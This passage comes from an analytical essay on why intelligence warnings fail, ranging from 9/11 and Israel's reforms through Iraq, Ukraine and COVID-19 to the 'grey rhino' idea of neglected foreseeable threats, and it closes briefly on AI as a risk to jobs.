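The commission concluded that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried", except for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The proposal to use them is convincing, although hindsight makes it look easier than it would have been. Clarke testified that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among many. Analysts would have had to make similar lists for truck bombs, boats and poison, and each list would have produced false alarms. The fourth step depends least on picking the right theory, because a stronger cockpit door also helps against an ordinary hijacker.

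### Zegart's organisational explanation

Zegart counts 11 occasions on which the CIA might have disrupted the plot and 12 on which the FBI might have. The commission lists ten for the two agencies together. Zegart blames the agencies' structure, culture and incentives, which had changed little since the Cold War. The FBI's 56 field offices worked separately. The offices in Phoenix, Minneapolis and New York each had a lead, but the agents working on each one did not know about the other two. The CIA valued keeping secrets over sharing them. Neither agency rewarded people for work that crossed its boundaries. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen major unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies, and 268 of them led to no action.

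Zegart also argues that Wohlstetter's theory of noise does not fit. CIA officers had identified the Malaysia meeting as important and reported on it to the heads of the CIA and FBI. The signal, she writes, "was found and then lost". The evidence about the two men strongly supports her.

Her count is weaker evidence. She writes that missing all 11 of the CIA's chances suggests that something fundamental was broken. But a list drawn up after a successful attack will consist entirely of misses, because the attack would not have happened if an agency had used one of these chances to stop the plot. Some entries also overlap, since the Phoenix memo accounts for several of the FBI's 12. To judge how badly the agencies performed, we would need to know how often they acted on similar leads in other cases.

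### What stopped other plots

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, studied some of those other cases in *The Plots That Failed* (2011). He examined 176 terrorist plots against American targets over 25 years that the authorities had foiled or that had failed for other reasons. The authorities stopped most of the foiled plots through informants, undercover officers, ordinary police work and tips from the public, rather than through analysts connecting scattered clues.

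Dahl's book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares intelligence failures with successes. Kimmel had only general warnings before Pearl Harbor. Six months later, codebreakers told his successor, Chester Nimitz, that Japan would attack Midway and roughly when, and Nimitz believed them and won the battle. In 1993 the FBI had an informant among men planning to bomb New York landmarks, and it arrested them. The warnings before al-Qaeda bombed the American embassy in Nairobi in 1998 were less precise, and Washington had turned down the ambassador's requests for a safer building. Dahl concludes that general warnings rarely lead to action, while specific ones usually do if leaders are receptive.

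The 176 cases are all failed plots, so they can show what stopped a plot but not how often officials received a specific lead and ignored it. They may also leave out plots that general precautions discouraged early. The summer of 2001 was also a partial exception to Dahl's rule. Reports that named no exact target still led the US Fifth Fleet to leave port in Bahrain and the embassy in Yemen to close. The reports seemed to point less clearly to an attack inside the United States, where the acting FBI director told field offices to have teams ready to collect evidence after an attack.

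### Which dangers an agency can imagine

In *Constructing Cassandra* (2013), Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn look at the stage before there is any warning to pass on. They argue that an agency's identity determines which hypotheses its members take seriously, and therefore what they collect and recognise as a signal. They describe a CIA that recruited similar people, preferred secrets to open sources, modelled its analysis on the natural sciences and pushed for consensus. They apply this argument to the Cuban missile crisis, the Iranian revolution, the Soviet collapse and September 11, and in each case identify people whose warnings were ignored.

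Some of the commission's evidence fits this theory well. The last national intelligence estimate on terrorism before the attacks, a 1997 update, called bin Laden a "terrorist financier" and did not mention al-Qaeda, although the agencies had already learned that he commanded his own group. Clarke said that his concern about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. The FAA's analysts, who usually dealt with hostage-taking, dismissed suicide hijacking because it was a poor way to take hostages. But the CIA also had a bin Laden unit and a director who had declared war on al-Qaeda, so the agency's identity didn't stop everyone there from seeing the danger. It is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory if every insider who was right is treated as an ignored prophet.

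The three explanations differ on which changes would have helped. If Zegart is right, the same people with the same evidence would have done better with one person in charge of the case. If Dahl is right, even badly organised agencies would usually have acted on a precise lead that reached a receptive leader. Jones and Silberzahn would expect CIA analysts to have missed the plot even with all the files on one desk. Researchers could test this claim by giving disguised files from a little-known case to analysts inside and outside the agency and comparing the theories they propose.

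The weeks around the millennium come closest to a natural test of the first two explanations. Jordan had arrested 16 al-Qaeda plotters, and a US customs officer had caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border to attack Los Angeles airport. The commission found that the agencies, though still unreformed, then shared information unusually well, which favours Dahl. But the CIA supervisor put Dwight's message on hold in the same period, in early January 2000, which favours Zegart.

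Moussaoui's arrest is harder for Dahl to explain. The Minneapolis agents had a suspect in custody and believed he meant to seize an aircraft, so they had a fairly specific lead and were receptive to it. But they could not search his belongings, because they and their headquarters misunderstood the law. Dahl can reply that the leaders who mattered were at headquarters, but whether a lead reaches them, and with what supporting evidence, depends largely on the organisation.

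## What reforms after surprise attacks achieved, 1974 to 2026

After a surprise attack, governments usually order an inquiry and then reorganise their intelligence services. Israel and the United States both did so after the 1973 war, and the United States did so again after September 11. With each change, reformers tried to fix a weakness in how governments turned evidence into action, and later events tested most of the changes.

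| Reform | Link to mend | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Rival analysts and a devil's advocate office (Israel, from 1974) | Interpreting | Hamas's attack, 2023 |
| A dedicated warning officer (United States, 1978 to 2011) | Passing on and believing | Results before and after abolition |
| A national director and a counterterrorism centre (United States, 2004) | Passing on | Fort Hood and Detroit, 2009 |

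### Rival analysts in Israel

The Agranat Commission issued its first report on April 1, 1974, according to the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *The "Agranat Commission" Report*. The commission wanted ministers to hear more than Military Intelligence's estimate. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) lists the commission's four proposals: give the prime minister an intelligence adviser from outside the army, strengthen the foreign ministry's research unit, create an analysis unit in the Mossad, and limit Military Intelligence to military questions. A 1963 commission had already proposed the adviser and the stronger foreign ministry unit, with little result.

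Israel created the analysis units but left Military Intelligence in charge of the national estimate. Kuperwasser (2007), who ran Military Intelligence's research division until 2006, writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* that the Mossad, the foreign ministry and Shin Bet (the domestic security service) gained new analysis departments, and that the army's regional commands wrote estimates to compete with those from headquarters. He adds that Military Intelligence was still the only agency able to give a complete picture. Several attempts to install an adviser failed because the agencies let it be known that they would isolate anyone who took the job, and because prime ministers did not want a go-between. Roll reports that Zvi Zamir, the Mossad's director in 1973, also blamed politics. Zamir thought that the foreign and defence ministers of 1974 did not want the prime minister,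 Yitzhak Rabin, to gain more power over intelligence, and that Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel.

The devil's advocate office was a more original idea. According to All Israel News, Military Intelligence named it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means "on the contrary". Kuperwasser says that experienced officers whom the analysts respected wrote papers attacking the official estimates and papers on sudden changes for the worse that nobody else expected. These went straight to the director of Military Intelligence and all the main decision-makers. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo without being criticised by senior officers. Few did, perhaps because, as Kuperwasser suggests, the official estimate already included their views. Junior officers may also have doubted that they would escape criticism.

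This design answers part of Betts's objection to permanent dissenters, because officers who argue from evidence are more useful to a leader than someone who objects to everything. But a busy minister who knows the office exists to disagree can still discount its papers before reading them.

### The test of October 7, 2023

In 2022, as described earlier, officers in Unit 8200 dismissed a report of Hamas's attack plan as imaginary. The army published parts of its internal review in early 2025. As Roll summarises them, Military Intelligence believed that Hamas was deterred and that its leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. Officers therefore misread signs of an attack that Hamas had been planning for years. They did not question their belief even when they had evidence against it, some of it from the last few hours before the attack. In May 2023 the intelligence officer of the army's southern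 command warned that Unit 8200 was collecting too little on Gaza, but the gaps remained. Shin Bet's own review, published in March 2025, found that the agency had also largely misread the signals and had collected too little intelligence.

Israel had only one agency assessing Egypt and Syria in 1973. It had more than one assessing Gaza in 2023, but they shared the mistaken belief that Hamas cared most about ruling Gaza. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two agencies misses one attack in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of attacks. If they share an assumption, so that the second agency misses 90% of the attacks that the first one misses, both will miss 18%, and the second agency adds almost nothing. Israel's position in 2023 was close to the second case. Its political leaders held the same belief as the agencies, and Roll thinks much of it came from the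 leaders, because their policy depended on that belief being true.

Some people in Israel did dissent, but more senior figures overruled them. Israel also had an office whose job was to dissent, and the estimate still did not change. A government can therefore have such an office for half a century and still be badly surprised. One failure does not prove the office useless, since it may have corrected other mistakes that never became public.

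The evidence about the 2023 attack comes mainly from agencies that investigated themselves. Ynetnews' *Between accountability and absurdity* describes the army as the only national body to have comprehensively reviewed the lead-up to the attack, and Roll found the government reluctant to appoint an official commission.

Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that the reservists want a critical oversight body inside the army, which would repeat the reform of the 1970s. According to All Israel News, Military Intelligence plans to teach its officers far more Arabic and more about Islam and Arab culture, subjects it admits neglecting. This training seems more promising than another oversight body, because a critic has to know a lot about Hamas to propose a better theory of what it wants.

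### The American warning officer

The 1973 war also surprised Washington. American officials concluded that their agencies had reported signs of war but nobody had turned them into a clear warning. In August 1974 the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA and nominally the other agencies, proposed an "alert memorandum" to tell policymakers early that a crisis might be developing. *National Intelligence Warning*, a declassified article from the NSA, reports about 24 of these memoranda in two years, then none for more than two years around the change of administration in 1977.

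In August 1978, staff of the House Intelligence Committee recommended putting one person in charge of warning. The Director of Central Intelligence then appointed Richard Lehman as the first National Intelligence Officer for Warning, and the memoranda resumed that November. The article calls many of their judgments "remarkably accurate" but does not give the figures for missed crises and false alarms needed to judge this. A directive from the director limited the new warning system to strategic warning, the kind Dahl found least likely to make leaders act.

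The post lasted until 2011. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, mentions its abolition but gives no reason. The most likely reason is a reorganisation by James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence. In a statement quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized*, Clapper said he was cutting or reducing functions that were not core missions and that no law or executive order required. He also appointed a manager for every region and topic, each responsible for all the agencies' work on it, as *Change and Continuity* describes. A separate officer for warning in general could then easily look redundant.

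The agencies then relied on the principle that every analyst is a warning analyst. The scholars John Gentry and Joseph Gordon criticise this because they think few people are good at warning. Proctor replies that nobody has shown how the talents of a warning analyst differ from those of any good analyst. But he agrees that the work needs a different frame of mind. Analysts normally look for the most probable outcome, while a warning analyst has to consider what is merely possible. Proctor doubts that most people can switch between the two.

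The principle also risks repeating what happened with Mihdhar and Hazmi, when nobody in particular was responsible because everyone was. Proctor thinks an agency can do without a warning office if it explicitly assigns each part of the work to someone, which seems a sensible minimum. The record since the post ended in 2011 does not show that it was indispensable, because the agencies gave one of their best warnings, about Ukraine, 11 years later.

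### A national director and a counterterrorism centre

The 2004 reforms were meant to get agencies to share information. The 9/11 Commission thought the Director of Central Intelligence had too many jobs: running the CIA, managing the other agencies and advising the president. In December 2004 Congress passed an act that gave the last two jobs to a new Director of National Intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (2011) called the act the most comprehensive reform of the intelligence community since its creation more than 50 years before. The act also put the new National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) into law. The centre brings together what the agencies know about international terrorism. It can assign responsibilities to other agencies, but Congress barred it from directing their operations, so it has less power than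 the commission wanted.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), published on August 31, checked what had become of these and other recommendations. Besides creating the director and the centre, the government had adopted proposals to keep domestic intelligence in the FBI, publish the total intelligence budget and set up a centre on weapons of mass destruction. It had refused to move the CIA's paramilitary work to the Pentagon, and it still had no complete biometric system for recording travellers' departures. The least progress was on Congress's own oversight of intelligence, which the commission had called "dysfunctional". Congress adopted neither of the commission's proposed alternatives, a joint committee or committees with power over both policy and money.

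The committee concluded that the adopted reforms had largely succeeded in helping to prevent another attack on the scale of September 11. It also found that agencies shared intelligence far better than in 2001, but it listed several remaining gaps. Operational details may still not meet the threshold for a formal report, as happened with the CIA's reporting on one of the hijackers. Agencies have recently written more papers that only their own leaders can see. Departments outside the intelligence community, such as Agriculture and Commerce, still miss information they need.

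The committee was less satisfied with how the director's job had worked out. By law the director is the president's main intelligence adviser, but presidents have sometimes preferred the head of the CIA. A former director complained in The American Interest's *Unfinished Business* (2012) that the White House had excluded him from final meetings because some officials thought an intelligence officer should give an assessment and then leave. Dennis Blair, an early director, lost the job after a dispute with the CIA's director over a plan that the government never carried out, according to The Intercept's *Donald Trump Hopes to Abolish Intelligence Chief Position, Reverse CIA Reforms* (2016). The director's office also grew well beyond the few hundred people first planned, and in August 2025 it announced large cuts. It ended its Strategic Futures Group and largely absorbed the weapons centre,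 which Congress had expanded during the COVID-19 pandemic to cover biological threats. Betts had predicted that reforms would weaken as the shock that prompted them faded.

Preparing for the last surprise also left the United States less prepared for other threats. The House Intelligence Committee found that spending on counterintelligence, the work of stopping foreign spies, had failed to keep pace during two decades of focus on terrorism, and that China and Russia had exploited this.

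### Fort Hood and Detroit

Two attacks in late 2009 tested the new arrangements. At Fort Hood in Texas, Nidal Hasan, an Army major, killed 13 people and wounded more than 30. Hasan had been in contact with a known terrorist in Yemen, but that information had again not been passed on to all the agencies.

The second case, in December, was different. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb on an airliner approaching Detroit, but it failed to detonate. Analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC already had access to information about him. But the staff responsible for the watch list did not search every available database, searches on his name were incomplete or faulty, and one finished report went out late. President Obama called this "a failure to integrate and understand the intelligence that we already had."

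In 2001 the FBI could not connect the clues about Mihdhar because the CIA had not sent them. In 2009 analysts had received the relevant clues but still did not connect them. The weak point was now interpretation, which sharing had probably made harder because each analyst could see far more reports about people who were no threat. In response, the government let the NCTC obtain and keep more data from federal databases in 2012. That helps if the missing clue is in a database the centre could not previously use, but it does little if an analyst does not search the databases already available.

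### Iraq and the cost of overcorrecting

In an October 2002 national intelligence estimate, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles or revived nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It attributed part of the mistake to analysts' determination not to underestimate Iraq again. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found Iraq's nuclear programme much further advanced than analysts had believed.

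Signal detection theory predicts this kind of overcorrection after a miss. September 11 added to the pressure, because critics were already blaming the agencies for failing to connect scattered clues. The attacks probably did more to make leaders willing to act on the estimate than to shape it, because analysts had formed their view of Iraq much earlier.

The estimate also shows the limits of rival analysis. It included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau on the nuclear judgment. The bureau was right, but its dissent did not stop the war. In 1973, Israel's Military Intelligence had failed to tell leaders about its analysts' doubts, but telling leaders is not enough if they are content with the majority view.

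### Ukraine and a finer scale

The false alarm about Iraq made a true warning harder to believe 20 years later, when the French and German governments doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine. Ikani also attributes their doubts to the fall of Kabul to the Taliban in August 2021, which had surprised the US government only months earlier. A French insider explained that people considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation", a reputation that no reorganisation of US agencies could have repaired quickly.

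Whether the warning about Ukraine succeeded depends on whose response one looks at, and Ikani proposes a scale that can record such differences. It has three dimensions:

- The analytical dimension is whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time.
- The process dimension is whether the warning reached the people able to act.
- The political dimension is whether those people took it seriously and considered what to do.

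Each receives one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, and complete failure. A warning can be a full success even if it doesn't prevent the event. Ikani gives Washington's handling of the Ukraine warning as an example. The article grades three other cases in detail.

| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian interference in the US election, 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
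| Russia's annexation of Crimea, 2014 (European Union) | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |
| COVID-19 (United Kingdom) | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |

In the 2016 case, American intelligence knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's computers. The FBI agent who received the warning telephoned the committee's switchboard, which transferred him to a help desk. The employee who eventually spoke to him doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, nine months after the first call. Before Russia annexed Crimea, by contrast, the warnings reached officials. The EU's consulate there reported Russian troop movements, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their colleagues in person, but other officials dismissed the two men as hawks. Calling both cases warning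 failures hides that the first needed a working telephone contact and the second needed ministers willing to listen.

On this scale, Detroit would count as a complete analytical failure because nobody produced a meaningful warning for others to pass on or believe. Ukraine would count as a complete success in Washington and a political failure in Paris and Berlin. The scale suits the Iraq estimate less well. The estimate would rate highly on process and receptivity, because it reached the president and he accepted it and acted on it, but the threat was not there. Ikani allows that leaders may dismiss a warning on its substance, and Iraq shows why that matters, since a reform that makes leaders more receptive is an improvement only if the warnings are usually right.

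### Which reforms have evidence behind them

Better sharing between agencies is the reform with the best evidence of success. The failure in 2001 to pass on what the CIA knew is well documented, the rules and habits behind it have changed, and the errors at Detroit were mostly of another kind. The House Intelligence Committee also thinks better sharing has helped the authorities find people in the United States who were openly working with foreign terrorist groups. This fits Dahl's finding that specific leads stop plots, since sharing helps a lead reach someone who can use it. Fort Hood and the remaining gaps show that the problem is only partly fixed.

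The evidence for the national director is mostly the opinion of experienced people. It is reasonable to think that one person could not do all three of the old jobs, but it is hard to identify an attack that the new post prevented. Blair (2011), in *Prepared Statement of Dennis C. Blair*, cited the operation that killed Osama bin Laden as a success of intelligence reform, and added that it was the agencies' most urgent mission and had a clear objective. The operation shows that the agencies could cooperate when they knew whom they were looking for, but they usually don't know that before a surprise attack. The warning officer's record is too thin to judge. The evidence is weakest for rival analysts and devil's advocates, because in 2002 and 2023 leaders kept believing the main estimate despite hearing dissent.

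These judgments may be unfair to all the reforms, because prevented attacks are seldom visible. The committee says that agencies must often keep successes secret to protect their sources, while failures reach the newspapers. It also acknowledges that luck, alert citizens and foreign police have stopped plots.

The absence of another September 11 is weaker evidence that the reforms worked than it may seem. Suppose the chance of such an attack was 2% a year without the reforms and 1% if they worked. The chance of no such attack in the 22 years after 2004 would then be 64% if the reforms failed (0.98^22) and 80% if they worked (0.99^22). By Bayes' rule, those quiet years would multiply the odds that the reforms worked by only 1.25. Someone who had expected a 10% chance each year without the reforms should be more impressed, because the same calculation multiplies the odds by 3.3. Bruce Hoffman,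 a terrorism scholar, told the committee that the result was "a towering achievement" and recalled that after 2001 such a result had been a matter of faith and hope. But the quiet years also suggest that people who expected frequent attacks had overestimated the danger.

The committee can see classified files, so it could get better evidence by taking a random sample of serious plots since 2004, including those that came to nothing. For each plot, it would record how it ended and whether a shared report, a named official or a dissenting paper had changed what anyone did.

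## Grey rhinos: threats foreseen and neglected, 2004 to 2020

Reformers after 1973 and 2001 mostly tried to get better warnings to leaders. That does little good when leaders believe a warning but don't act on it. From 2004, writers on business and risk took up this problem, using cases such as accounting fraud, debt crises and disease as well as terrorism.

### Predictable surprises and black swans

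Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, two experts on negotiation, published *Predictable Surprises* in 2004. Two of their main cases were September 11 and the fall of the energy company Enron. The book's jacket text, reproduced by Menrva Books, describes September 11 as following "a stream of warning signs". ISTARI's *Predictable Surprises*, a summary of their Harvard Business Review article, lists psychological, organisational and political barriers to preparing for such disasters. Wohlstetter and Zegart had covered much of the first two, but the political barrier was less familiar in studies of surprise attack. According to Wikipedia's *Predictable surprise*, preventing a disaster may require changes that do not benefit competing interests. Those interests can resist the changes.

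Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) is about events that almost nobody expects. Its prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, uses September 11 as an example, though Taleb calls the attack a black swan only for the victims, since the hijackers knew it was coming. He argues that if people had found the risk conceivable on September 10, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attack would not have happened. He makes a similar argument about the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and concludes, "What you know cannot really hurt you."

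The 9/11 Commission's evidence counts against this. Officials had considered suicide hijackings before 2001, but nobody had strengthened the cockpit doors. Taleb's own prologue suggests why. He imagines a legislator who forces airlines to install secure cockpit doors just in time to prevent the attack. Because the attack never happens, nobody learns that the doors prevented it. The airlines resent the expense, pilots complain, and voters may well remove the legislator from office. If Taleb is right about this, a threat people know about can still hurt them, because acting on it may damage the career of whoever is in charge.

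### Wucker's definition, stages and types

Michele Wucker covered Argentina as a financial journalist in 2001, when its economy collapsed. In *Move Over, Black Swan* (2016), a Carnegie Council talk, she recalls writing about a proposal for creditors to give up roughly 30% of what Argentina owed them. Bankers told her that everybody thought this was necessary, but that they would lose their jobs if they said so publicly. The creditors ended up losing more than 70%. When Greece faced a similar crisis a decade later, its private creditors discussed the problem openly and agreed to a restructuring at the last minute. Wucker wanted to know why some people who see a crisis coming act and others don't.

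Michele Wucker's book *The Gray Rhino* (2016) defines a gray rhino as "a highly probable, high-impact threat: something we ought to see ...", as quoted by Kalb (2016) in *Q&A with Michele Wucker*. She wrote it partly because people were using black swans as "cop-outs" after disasters that others had predicted. She told GARP, an association of risk managers, that she had not set out to debunk Taleb, and she thinks gray rhinos and black swans can fit together. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many people had warned about individual dangers, but those dangers interacted in a way that was very hard to predict.

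Wucker describes five stages in the response to a grey rhino:

1. Denial. People filter out what they don't want to hear. A little of this helps them absorb a shock, but it does harm if it lasts.
2. Muddling. Everyone knows about the problem and finds reasons to leave it for later.
3. Diagnosing. People work out what kind of threat they face and which remedies have worked elsewhere.
4. Panic. The threat is very close, so people are more likely to act but less likely to choose well.
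5. Action. A few determined people usually start, and larger groups follow.

Early action is the cheapest and the most likely to succeed, but it is also the least likely to happen.

In *Do "Gray Rhinos" Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?* (Jaye, 2017), Wucker also distinguishes four types of rhino. A charging rhino needs immediate attention. A recurring rhino, such as influenza or a financial crisis, has happened before, so people have some idea of what to do. A meta-rhino is a structural weakness that makes other threats harder to handle, such as a company board whose members all have the same background. Israel's dependence on a single agency's estimates in 1973 would be another example. An unidentified rhino is a threat whose nature is still unclear.

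### Pandemic preparedness before COVID-19

Several official bodies and research centres warned of a pandemic in the years before COVID-19. *Once upon a time there were black swans* (Lall, 2020) reports that the RAND Corporation surveyed international threats to the United States in 2012 and singled out a pandemic. Insurance Thought Leadership's *COVID-19 Is No Black Swan* notes that Britain's National Risk Register rated pandemic influenza a top risk for both likelihood and impact. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up the year before, warned in *A World at Risk* (2019) that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. In October an American research centre simulated a coronavirus pandemic, and the real one began within about two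 months.

Governments had gone through most of Wucker's stages by then, but not in her order. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 in West Africa caused the panic, and some action followed. WHO set up a new emergencies programme, and in 2017 four governments, two foundations and the World Economic Forum started a coalition to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases. Diagnosis came next, and by July 2019, 59 countries had written national plans for health emergencies and 51 had worked out what theirs would cost.

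Muddling came next. In 2018 only a third of countries had the capacities that a binding treaty required for detecting and responding to outbreaks. The G7 governments had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build these capacities, but had not monitored whether they were keeping the promise. The board also found that governments had carried out many recommendations from earlier inquiries poorly or not at all. Denial came last, when the disease was already spreading. On March 19, 2020, President Trump said, "Nobody has ever seen anything like this before," a remark that the economist Jeffrey Frankel quotes in *Black Swans Like COVID-19 are Predictable*. The board called the pattern "a cycle of panic and neglect", which describes this history better than a sequence that ends in action.

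Governments were reluctant to spend even small sums on preparing. The board wanted them to give $100 million a year to WHO's contingency fund for emergencies. The World Bank had estimated that an influenza pandemic like that of 1918 would cost $3 trillion. If one came every hundred years, the cost would average $30 billion a year, or 300 times what the board wanted for the fund. The fund could not have prevented a pandemic by itself, so this ratio is not an estimate of the return on the money. But there was some evidence that preparing worked, as the board credits it with helping Uganda to isolate Ebola cases quickly and South Korea to contain a threatened outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2018.

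Even so, the pandemic only partly fits the model of a warning that was believed but not acted on. In *Black Swans Like COVID-19 are Forecastable*, Frankel calls it a known unknown, because experts knew a pandemic could happen, and probably would eventually, but could not say when. In Davis's terms, governments had strategic warning for years but could not have had tactical warning until the virus appeared. Ikani's poor grades for Britain, which include a complete failure of process, suggest that warnings about COVID-19 itself also failed to reach anyone who could have acted. Much of the earlier planning was for influenza, so even a government that had followed all the advice might have had to improvise.

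### Why leaders neglect threats they believe in

A sensible, well-informed leader can still neglect a threat like this. Suppose a programme costs 2 and would avert a loss of 20 in the next pandemic, and the chance of a pandemic is 2% a year. Over 50 years the chance of at least one is 64%, so the expected saving is 12.8 (0.64 × 20). But a leader with a four-year term has only a 7.8% chance of seeing a pandemic in office, so the expected saving during the term is 1.6, which is less than the programme costs.

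A more patient government may still refuse if most of the benefit goes abroad. If a country pays the whole cost and receives a tenth of the saving, it can expect to get back only 1.28 over the 50 years. The board calls preparedness "a global public good", and each government has a reason to let others pay for it.

The people who would lose from a remedy also tend to be better organised than the people it would save. In Argentina, banks were earning large fees from debt restructurings that made the problem worse, and bankers had an incentive to protect their quarterly bonuses. Kodak invented the digital camera but held it back to protect its existing business. People with fees or a business to protect know what they stand to lose, while the future victims of a pandemic don't know that they will be among them. Wucker adds that many people do nothing because they fear blame for choosing the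 wrong remedy.

### What voters reward

The best evidence on political credit comes from American natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared the vote for the president's party in more than 3,000 counties with federal spending there on disaster relief and on preparedness in the previous three years. It covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and controlled for permanent differences between counties and for the national mood in each election.

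Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the incumbent party's share of the vote by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Federal spending was consistent with these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

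Healy and Malhotra then estimated what the neglected spending was worth. A 1% increase in preparedness over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next one by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so:

saving per extra dollar = (0.00105 × $47 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) = $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37

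That covers a single election cycle. They put the total at about $15 after including later cycles, discounted at 4% a year, and assuming the protection wears out at 6% a year. The estimate is rough, since the margin of error on the 0.105% alone would allow anything from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a very good return. It is also an average, so the next project may do less good if the government has already chosen the most urgent ones.

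The study casts doubt on some simple explanations for the voters' behaviour. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters were not just forgetting. They also failed to reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main reason. Voters did reward relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending was collective, so the study cannot show whether voters would reward a payment for, say, strengthening their own roofs.

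Voters sometimes support protection after a very visible disaster. Experts had warned about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The next year, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. But concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern, though the polls asked different questions, which probably exaggerates the fall.

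A later study, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), found that people oppose preparedness spending because they misunderstand its benefits rather than because they lack experience with disasters. If so, explaining the benefits may win more support than living through another disaster. Healy and Malhotra offer some tentative evidence for this from Project Impact, a federal programme that gave grants to local communities in the late 1990s and involved residents and businesses in preparing for disasters. The Democrats, who held the presidency, gained about 1.9% more in the counties that took part than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties might explain this.

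### Objections to the idea

People usually call something a grey rhino after it has done its damage, when hindsight bias makes it look obvious, but The National's *To avoid the next pandemic* describes the theory as "forward-looking", a way to get people to act on what is in front of them now. Some have used the term in advance, as China's People's Daily did in 2017 when it warned of grey rhinos in finance. Shares in smaller Chinese companies then fell by nearly 5% because investors expected a crackdown on speculation.

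Wucker's list from June 2016 is a better test. She combined the forecasts of several organisations and ranked five threats: the fragmentation of the European Union, shocks in financial markets, political instability in the United States, climate change and the Middle East. Britain voted to leave the European Union that month. Pandemics were not in her top five, although her theory could cover them. When an audience member asked about natural disasters, including Ebola, she said that many of them were recurring rhinos. A full test would also have to count the visible threats that never caused harm.

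The theory also gives limited help in choosing between threats. Wucker suggests asking which one is coming fastest, which would do the most damage, which is easiest to solve and whether solving it would help with others. She says this is a way to frame questions rather than a plan. The answers can conflict, since the threats easiest to agree on may not be the largest. A focus on highly probable threats can also mislead, as Blum and Paté-Cornell's model of Pearl Harbor showed. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 is worse on average than a 50% chance of losing 10, but only the smaller loss is probable enough to count as a grey rhino.

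The term is harder still to apply when experts disagree about how likely a threat is. Wucker was asked about a great earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, which she remembered as having about a one-in-ten chance in 50 years, and said she had "really struggled with it". People also use the term for dangers that are merely obvious. The World Economic Forum's *How can we overcome the most likely risks of 2016?* (2016) discusses the spread of weapons of mass destruction in these terms, although the forum's survey had ranked it the second least likely of that year's risks.

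A defender of the term can answer that an unlikely event becomes likely over a long enough period. For example, a 2% yearly chance becomes a 64% chance over 50 years. This is a good answer for influenza, because past pandemics give some idea of the yearly chance. It is much weaker for a threat with no precedent, because experts dispute the yearly chance itself.

### Who has applied the term to AI

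Wucker discussed AI in her book as an unidentified rhino. She told Jaye in 2017 that the threats were still unclear in many ways, and that the only certain effect of AI and similar technologies was huge disruption to job markets. This stretches her definition, since it is hard to call a threat obvious while its nature is unknown.

Others who call AI a grey rhino have also mostly had jobs in mind. *We asked the world's leading experts and employers* (Monahan, 2024) drew on the views of more than 20 experts and described AI as part of a "herd of Gray Rhinos" for the future of work. Monahan runs the research institute of Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. In the institute's survey, 36% of business leaders did not expect generative AI to disrupt their workforce. Another 52% did and were starting to plan for it, so about half were not ignoring the threat.

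A November 2025 article in Stuff covers the risk that attackers will use AI to design toxins, drone swarms or cyberattacks, and the risk that lawsuits or market shocks will end the AI boom. It calls these dangers "grey swans", meaning rare events that people can foresee but don't adequately prepare for. That term may suit an AI catastrophe better than "grey rhino" while experts disagree about the odds, because it doesn't require the danger to be probable.

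## How often disasters followed explicit, ignored warnings

Somebody had warned of nearly every surprise described so far, from the German invasion of the Soviet Union to COVID-19. These cases cannot show how often disasters follow ignored warnings, because writers often pick them for their striking warnings. Measuring that requires counting both how many disasters somebody had warned of and how many warnings came true, two figures that people often confuse.

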